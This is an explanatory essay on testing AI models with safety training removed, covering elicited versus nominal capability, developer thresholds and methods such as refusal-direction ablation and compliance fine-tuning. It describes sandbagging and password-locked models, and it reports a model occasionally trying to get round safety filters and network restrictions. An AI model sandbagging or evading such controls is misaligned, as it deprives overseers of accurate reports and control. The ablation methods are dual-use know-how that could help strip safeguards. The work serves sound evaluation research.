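# Testing AI models with their safety training removed: elicited and nominal capability

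## What a model can do and what a test shows

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also train the same models to refuse requests for that kind of help. These refusals interfere with the tests, because a model that refuses a question scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Developers and outside evaluators therefore run many of these tests on versions of a model with the refusals trained away, the surrounding filters turned off and sometimes extra training added.

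OpenAI's gpt-oss is a clear example of the problem. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave it long-form questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused every one. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology, it scored higher than the experts. Refusals had little effect on the study's other biology tests, which used proxy tasks. These are safer tasks that require similar skills to the dangerous one, and the released model mostly answered them.

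### The layers between knowledge and score

Several layers lie between what a model has learned and the score it gets. Some add skill and others hide it. Post-training refers to everything below the first row of this table that changes the weights.

| Layer | What it is | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Training on a very large body of text to predict what comes next | Adds most of the knowledge |
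| Instruction training | Further training to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length | Adds some skill, and makes the rest usable |
| Refusal training | The part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests | Hides |
| System prompt | Standing text that the developer places ahead of each conversation | Both, depending on the text |
| Filters | Separate software that blocks a request or a reply | Hides |
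| Scaffold | Software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts | Usually adds, sometimes lowers the score |

Pre-training is the one place in this list where a safeguard could keep a model from learning a skill at all, and removing refusals will not give a model a skill it never learned. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the text for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. The halving seems to have had little effect, though. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss performed similarly in biology to o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that did not have the same cut.

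Techniques applied after pre-training also add skill, which a measure taken from pre-training alone will miss. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far very advanced systems may exceed human abilities, and wanted to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

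A system prompt can raise or lower a model's performance on a test. Models that act as agents sometimes fail because they lack a few general facts, such as the current date or how their tools work, and a few lines in the system prompt fix this. The prompt could also include an instruction to avoid a subject.

Filters are system-level safeguards, meaning protections outside the model's weights, so a person who downloads or steals the weights gets none of them. The protections around a model also change over time, even within one company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying heavily on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and monitoring during training, then relying more on the model's own behaviour and on system-level controls after release. A test report therefore needs to list which protections were active when the model was scored.

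### Why the raw model is rarely the one under test

Testers who say "post-training removed" rarely mean the raw pre-trained model, though the phrase suggests it. A raw model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. It also does badly on tasks that take many steps, for reasons that have little to do with the knowledge it gained in pre-training.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, measured this with GPT-4. Its testers assembled 195 tasks, among them repairing a faulty Linux server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions, and ran different versions of the model in the same simple scaffold. Raw GPT-4, with a worked example in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points). The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 reached 30% (plus or minus 6). METR judged that gain comparable to the step from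 GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. These are old models, and some of the gain may be an artefact, since METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. But a few more days of prompting seem unlikely to close a gap of that size.

METR then tried to improve the scaffold by adding better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was too small to be statistically significant. Two scaffolds from public projects did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a poor choice of scaffold can make a model look weaker than it is.

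The usual test version therefore keeps the instruction training and drops the refusals. This version, known as a helpful-only model, follows even harmful instructions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, calls such versions "low-refusal models" and describes them as kept for assessment only. Making one is a form of ablation, which means removing a single component to see what the rest does.

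The tested version may also be older than the released one. Developers often test a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training, and then have to judge whether later training changed anything important. The Forum's report calls the automated methods for checking this "not yet reliable".

### Nominal capability, elicited capability and the gap

Nominal capability is the score a model gets as released, with its refusals, system prompt and filters in place. Elicited capability is the score the same model reaches after a stated effort to draw out its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, can involve prompting, tools, sampling (many attempts at the same question) or further training. On the threat questions, gpt-oss had a nominal capability of zero and an elicited capability above 20%.

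Evaluators have to state the effort they made to elicit a capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the best score reachable with plausible further effort. An evaluator who reports the elicited score leaves a smaller gap than one who reports the nominal score. Nobody can observe the best reachable score, and evaluators learn about it only when someone gets a higher score from the same model, so a measured gap is at best a lower bound. METR, for example, first scored GPT-4 at 30%, then reached 38% with a better scaffold, and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

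In its guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) sorts a model's failures by how easily more work would fix them. Faulty reasoning about a difficult concept is a "real" failure, with no obvious fix, while a failure caused by a bug that cuts off the task instructions is "spurious". METR counts ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. The evaluator may fix a spurious failure and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives a refusal-adjusted score. On the threat questions this would raise gpt-oss from 0% to 100%, which is a safe upper limit but does not measure what the model knows. METR described its scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet fully tested.

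A refusal is visible in the transcript, but *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) examined hidden skills that leave no such sign. Researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Someone testing without the password would see willing but mediocre answers and could easily conclude that the model could do no better. Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, would look much the same.

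### Can it, and will it?

Capability is whether a model can do something, and propensity is whether it will. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its testing scheme on this distinction. It separates tests for dangerous capabilities from tests of a model's tendency to use them for harm, which it calls alignment evaluations, and it puts resistance to malicious users in the second group. Under this classification a refusal is a matter of propensity, so the 0.0 for gpt-oss records what the model tends to do, in a column meant for what it can do.

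A line of arithmetic shows how the two mix. Suppose a tester marks every refusal as wrong. Let r be the share of questions the model refuses and c its accuracy on the ones it answers. Then

score = (1 − r) × c.

When the refusal rate r is 1, the score is zero whatever the model's capability c, so the test doesn't measure capability at all. When r is tiny, the score is nearly c. That is why Wallace and colleagues accepted the ordinary version of OpenAI's o3 model for their cybersecurity tests, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. Between these extremes, capability is harder to calculate from the score, because a model tends to refuse the most dangerous questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answers may not carry over to those it refuses.

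A model can have either of the two properties without the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of an obedient model that is dangerous because it does what a malicious user asks. A badly behaved model, on the other hand, may lack the skill to do much damage. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a cautious rule, which treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. The rule assumes the worst about propensity, so only capability remains to be assessed. A test on a helpful-only model does roughly the same for misuse.

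### What follows when a model crosses a threshold

Developers use the scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of skill at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. They write these thresholds down in advance. According to the Forum, a typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

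Crossing a capability threshold leads to extra scrutiny, extra safeguards or both, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Some policies specify the safeguards in advance, while others call for a second assessment with the safeguards in place before the developer decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches Critical, the higher one, if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must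 then apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at this level. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October, and OpenAI released it to paying ChatGPT users with the protections it had built for Astra. So a model can cross even the highest threshold and still be sold, but crossing it changes the protections the model must have. The thresholds can also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework that defines them.

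A threshold of this kind refers to what a model can do, so a score lowered by refusals should not be compared with it. The Forum's good practices include checking whether a low score reflects limited skill, refusal or sandbagging. Even a score unaffected by refusal or sandbagging needs some allowance. In METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous AI agents, the evaluator first adjusts the measured result for what more elicitation or a larger model might add, then compares it with the threshold. This allowance is called the safety margin.

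### How the practice began

Dangerous-capability testing developed around the release of GPT-4 in 2023. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and keep running without human help before either model was widely released. OpenAI and its outside testers tested GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

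*Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared that year, with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. It already described much of the later practice. Shevlane and colleagues wanted testers to bring out hidden capabilities by prompting or further training, and to test models both with and without outside tools and filters. They warned that testing a finished product, especially one with safety training, probably reveals little about the underlying model. Their example of a capability that everyone had missed was chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much this improved its performance.

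A UK government paper on emerging safety processes, written after leading companies made a set of commitments in July 2023, asked developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be ready to pause if those protections were missing. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended that developers give outside evaluators at least a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off.

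By April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had listed the use of low-refusal models among the common good practices of its field. Its report does not name the companies that kept such models, so it is better evidence that the practice had spread than of how thoroughly anyone followed it. For examples of the tests, the report cites system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's testing and safeguards, including those for OpenAI's Deep Research and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later that year, OpenAI used a helpful-only o3 for comparison in the gpt-oss study, to approximate what an attacker might get from the released o3 by jailbreaking it.

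## Why capability tests use the strongest version of a model

Someone who wants to misuse a model will try to get around its refusals and filters, so a test of dangerous skills has to cover what the model can do once they are bypassed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says tests should approximate the full capability that the relevant attacker could extract. Attackers can gain access to a model in several ways, and each calls for testing a somewhat different version of it.

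### Routes to harm and the version to test

A jailbreak is a request worded so that the public version of a model answers something it would normally refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, note that jailbreaks keep succeeding on different models as attacks and defences both develop. A developer can't test attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it can test a helpful-only model, which behaves roughly as if a jailbreak had already worked. The developer should turn the filters off and run the model at its highest settings with the best scaffold available, because an attacker may have both.

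Some companies also let customers train a closed model further on the company's servers. They usually screen the training data, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the screening. At the time of their review, Google's Vertex AI service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the data. A developer that sells this access should test a version with extra training, since its customers can make one.

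A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the filters behind and can train the refusals away in private. The right version for testing this threat is a helpful-only model plus whatever further training the thief could afford, which for a government might be a great deal. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that share the same weights, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think that such states were making this a priority. Keeping a helpful-only copy for testing adds to the risk, because a thief could steal that copy too.

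When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model without stealing it, and the developer can't take it back. OpenAI therefore includes fine-tuning in its tests when it plans to release the weights, as it did for gpt-oss. A decision to publish the weights of an existing model, or to let customers fine-tune the model, also reopens the assessment if the earlier reports no longer apply.

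Companies sometimes give vetted customers a version of a model with fewer safeguards so that they can do work the public product blocks, such as looking for security flaws. Testers should examine that version with the tools those customers will use. The main protection left is the vetting, which OpenAI lists among its safeguards as "trust-based access".

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause harm without an attacker. Its refusals would offer little protection, because they depend on the model's own inclination to refuse. OpenAI lists separate safeguards for this case, including close oversight of the model's actions and limits on its permissions. A developer may also argue that the model lacks the skill to do severe harm on its own. To support that argument, the developer needs a test that refusals can't distort and must account for sandbagging,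 since a misaligned model might have a reason to underperform deliberately. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

Misalignment is a matter of propensity, so testing for it requires the model that people will actually use. A helpful-only version is a poor guide because its training differs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports that monitoring of its use inside the company found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, a rate that a test of a helpful-only version could not have established.

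### Why underestimating costs more

A developer that underestimates a model leaves out safeguards the model needs, and may not learn of the mistake until someone has done serious harm. If it overestimates the model, it builds unnecessary safeguards, which it can usually loosen later. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a type of capability most closely only if the harm would be immediate or irreversible.

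A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous skill, L the expected loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth building when

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If L is a thousand times C, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough to justify acting. Nobody knows L precisely, but for harm on the scale OpenAI describes, a developer should act well before it is sure.

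Companies have sometimes treated a model as having a dangerous capability before they were certain that it did. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests. Similarly, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1, though it admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold.

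Overestimating a model's capability also has drawbacks. A Critical rating can halt development, and Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Overly broad filters also hinder honest users. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users of Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic had prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner, and promised to improve precision afterwards.

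Once the safeguards are in place, the exact score matters less to the developer. Anthropic says it may then discuss in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort, but outsiders learn less about what the model can do, and the next developer facing the same decision has less information to use.

### What companies and rules require

OpenAI already described testing for "any possible worst-case scenarios" in its first framework, a beta version. Version 2, from April 2025, is more specific. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after release. OpenAI runs automated tests first and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached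 a threshold. If the results leave doubt, its internal safety group can ask for more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or an assessment by outside experts.

This is a strong standard, though OpenAI may not always have met it. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies should also train special versions for each dangerous task. According to the post, only OpenAI has committed to doing this, and there is limited evidence that it has followed through. The gpt-oss study is one clear case in which it did.

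Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it regularly tests models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishes the findings. For the automated biology tests on Opus 5, Anthropic ran several snapshots and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. Picking the highest of several noisy scores biases the estimate upwards, but it avoids relying on a snapshot that happens to do badly.

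The choice of snapshot can determine whether a model's score passes a threshold. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on its long virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan how to acquire a virus. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other. Since 0.802 was the best of several results, testing only the final snapshot might have put the model below the threshold on the first task. On a separate set of virology questions with images, the choice of snapshot probably made no difference, because Opus 5 scored 0.59, well above the human expert average of 0.221.

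Anthropic also checks whether models still refuse tasks in these tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes an earlier system card in which Anthropic described a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained snapshots. Another Claude model searched them for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that the tested model had considered either.

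However, the final judgement of a model's capability does not rest on test scores alone. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests and sometimes did slightly better, yet Anthropic concluded that it was the less capable model. Part of the evidence was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5, which kept getting stuck checking its own work, had two attempts at different effort settings and produced 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other.

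I would not treat that comparison as strong evidence of a limit on Opus 5. It covers three runs, and a better prompt or scaffold might fix the habit of endless checking. METR would probably call it a spurious failure. Anthropic had also skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants for Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5.

Outside these two companies, practice varies. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI removed the safeguards when it tested for knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and reported the released model's refusals separately. Bowen and colleagues found much less when they reviewed what companies had published by early 2025:

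- Google reported dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on. It mentioned that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rates.
- Meta's public account of its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence, which did not make clear which version it had tested. In its cybersecurity tests, models described as running "without guardrails" still refused some requests.
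- Alibaba published a brief check of how often Qwen-2 complied with harmful requests, but no test of dangerous skills.
- DeepSeek reported no safety tests for DeepSeek-V3.

The gaps for Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek matter most, because these companies release open weights and have published little or nothing about what their models could do without refusals.

Regulators have begun to address this. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's second draft, as Bowen and colleagues quote it, would have had developers compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, and assess capability and propensity separately. SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed, did not explicitly require developers to report both. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the EU code and a later California law,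 while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

A version of a model with safeguards lifted can itself be a product, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters that screen for requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Other filters screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities and for work on building rival frontier models. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic first offered it to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who defend critical software.

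Mythos 5 and Fable 5 therefore differ sharply in nominal capability. In tests of skills such as writing working attacks on software, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 generated the responses once the filters triggered. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure the underlying capabilities and Fable 5 to measure what the public would get.

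Mythos 5 was still not the least restricted version. Lifting the filters for trusted customers is a smaller change than removing refusals from the model itself. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for expert red-teaming, trials with human participants and the automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for the automated tests on novel weapons, which included tasks such as designing RNA sequences, where refusals did not lower the scores.

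A verdict also depends on the wording of the threshold, as well as the strength of the test. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers but could not replace most kinds of world-class specialist. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a recent revision had narrowed the threshold from significant help for such attackers to replacing scarce expertise. Under the old wording, as thezvi gives it, Anthropic's finding could have put Mythos 5 over the threshold. Anthropic still added new biology filters to Fable 5, the public version.

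Other releases have followed the same pattern. In September 2026 Anthropic released a successor pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model can help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Customers like these use models without most of the safeguards, so a test with most safeguards on would not measure what their version can do.

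### The case against testing the worst case

Most people will never use the version that gets the highest score. A member of the public who asks Fable 5 for help with an attack gets an answer from Opus 4.8 at best, and Anthropic found its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Attackers also differ in skill, and Anthropic notes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is hard and error-prone even for expert researchers who have used such models a lot. A score from a skilled team testing a model that doesn't refuse can therefore greatly overstate what an ordinary criminal could do with the released product.

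This is a good reason not to treat an elicited score as an estimate of risk. In its model card, xAI likewise describes a high score as evidence of greater capability but "not necessarily increased risk". But this is a much weaker reason to run capability tests on the released version, because the low score would come largely from the safeguards, and the developer is running the test to decide how strong those safeguards need to be.

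Critics also argue for judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Withholding a dangerous answer achieves little, they say, if it is already in a library or available from another company's model. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its High threshold for biology counts only the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk and must announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

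The choice of baseline makes a large difference. A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as 2021, includes all the danger that AI has added since then. If every company instead compares its new model with the latest rival, each increase can look small while the total keeps growing. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival slows this growth but may not stop it.

Marginal risk is also hard to measure without strong elicitation. To show that a new model adds little risk beyond an existing one, a developer has to know what both can do under strong elicitation. Comparing their nominal scores may mostly show how often each model refuses. The marginal-risk argument therefore affects how a developer should use an elicited score, but the developer still has to obtain one.

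### Reporting scores before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues propose that companies report both kinds of score. They call a model that refuses nothing "pre-mitigation" and the protected one "post-mitigation". The terms suggest an order in time, but many developers train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they may have to build the unprotected version specially. The proposal sorts models into four groups:

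| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe behind a company's own service, if the weights stay secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

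A developer needs both scores to know which row and column it is in. The researchers tested the scheme on four models, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work, reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75% on weapons-related chemistry questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with fewer than 15%. OpenAI therefore needed to respond quite differently to GPT-4o and o1, even though the two models had similar knowledge.

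These results are more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring the models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough that the released models would answer them. They also chose the cut-off points, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, purely for illustration.

The elicited score should determine how well a company guards the model's weights, whether it can publish them and how strong its filters must be. The score with safeguards on helps the company decide whether a particular product is ready for a particular group of users. Bowen and colleagues treat both scores as lower bounds, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do and attackers may find jailbreaks that the testers missed. For either score, a reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one.

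Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on influence campaigns show why it is useful to have results from both versions of a model. The fully trained model refused to run the campaigns, but that result alone would leave open how much damage a jailbreak could do. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version, which remained well below the level of skill needed to run a campaign by itself.

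## How refusals are removed

Testers have four main ways to get a model that doesn't refuse. They can use a version that never had refusal training, train a finished model to comply, delete the internal signal that triggers refusals, or go back to the pre-trained model and prompt it with examples. All four can leave some refusals behind, and some of the methods also damage the model's abilities. Both problems lower the score on a test of dangerous skills, so testers need to check for them before they trust a low result.

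### Leaving out the harmlessness training

A company that trains its own models can split the training into two branches. Both start from the same pre-trained model and get the same instruction training. Only one branch also gets harmlessness training, which includes refusal training, and it becomes the product. The other becomes the helpful-only model. In principle, the helpful-only model has all the product's skills but was never trained to refuse requests.

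Anthropic describes the helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 as models where "safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed", which could mean a separate training branch or a later change to a trained model. It also found that some snapshots of the model did better on tests about weapons, and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. A gap in test scores between a helpful-only snapshot and the released model may therefore come partly from a difference in skill.

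The main drawback of a helpful-only branch is the expense. It needs its own training run, and the developer has to repeat any later improvement to the product on the branch to keep it up to date. The branch may also still refuse some requests, because a model can learn to refuse from its pre-training text alone.

### Training the model to comply

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it to comply with harmful requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They show it such requests paired with compliant answers, or reward it for complying, until it stops refusing. This usually takes little training, because the model already has the knowledge and can write a full answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that earlier research found that safety training in ordinary chat models mainly affects the first few words of a reply.

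Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, studied the removal of refusals in Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and compliance with open-ended versions of the more dangerous questions. The original models tended to refuse these open-ended questions. After compliance training, they mostly answered them, and the larger models knew at least as much biology as before.

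The researchers then estimated each model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance. A test that counts refusals as wrong is scored the same way. Once models of every size comply with most requests, the estimate depends mostly on knowledge, so removing refusals made the most difference in the largest models. The estimate assumes that accuracy on multiple-choice questions carries over to open-ended ones, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

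The results of compliance training depend heavily on the answers the trainer supplies. A model trained on short, vague answers may learn to answer every dangerous request that way, and would then look less capable than it is. It may also keep refusing requests on subjects the training didn't cover.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that three open models became more willing to answer harmful requests after training on ordinary, harmless instructions. Their scores for harmful compliance rose to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those scores are far too low for a capability test, but a customer who fine-tunes a model for everyday work could still weaken its safeguards without intending to. When the researchers pruned some of the models' weights before the same training, the smallest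 model scored 88% lower than its unpruned version, and the largest scored 32% lower.

### Removing the refusal direction

As a model processes a request, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction can correspond to a concept.

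Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to single requests, so the difference mainly reflects what separates the two sets. Scaled to a length of 1, it gives a unit vector r. To stop the model refusing, the researchers removed the part of every activation h that lies along r:

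h′ = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, measures how far the activation h extends along r. Subtracting r times this number from h leaves an activation with no component along r.

Here is an example with two dimensions. Suppose the activations average (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request produces h = (5, 5). Then

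r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7

h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

A harmless request with h = (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with r, and it also ends up at (0.8, −0.6). The two requests differed only along r, so after the edit the model can't tell them apart and has no basis for refusing one and answering the other. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions still distinguish the requests, so the model can still work out what each one means.

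The unedited models refused nearly all the harmful requests, and the edited models refused far fewer. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, and Google's Gemma 7B then declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues also showed that building the removal permanently into the weights had the same result. Doing so cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and required no harmful answers to train on. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to multiple-choice questions, still uses the same formulas to find and remove the direction.

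The edit worked less well on some models when they had a system prompt. Without one, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests, compared with 22.6% with its default system prompt. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference to Alibaba's Qwen models. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its wording didn't fully explain the gap. A tester who edits a model but leaves its system prompt in place could therefore still be measuring refusals.

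### Whether one direction is enough

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that control refusal independently, so removing one may leave others working. They also found cones, regions of the space in which every direction controls refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals over crime and hate speech, and replies to requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

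The two-dimensional example shows why some refusals remain when directions overlap by this much. Suppose another kind of refusal depends on the direction s = (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with r. Removing r from an activation of (5, 0), which lies entirely along s, leaves (3.2, −2.4), so 64% of the signal along s survives. At a similarity of 0.4, 84% would survive. Whether the remaining signal is enough to trigger a refusal depends on the model.

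When Joad and colleagues removed a direction taken from safety refusals, the models largely stopped making safety refusals but still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. On a common pool of refused prompts, most directions taken from a single kind of refusal did poorly. In Gemma 2, none of them reversed more than 14.1% of the refusals. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed between 69.5% and 87.1%, depending on the model. The different kinds of refusal therefore have a lot in common, but even the mixed direction did not remove all of them. The three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers make no claim about much larger ones.

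Safety refusals matter most in a test of dangerous skills, but other refusals can also affect the score. A model that declines to plan a laboratory procedure scores zero whether it declines because of the procedure's purpose or because it has no body.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model can therefore comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. If this makes its answers less thorough, counting refusals won't detect the effect.

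### What removing the direction costs

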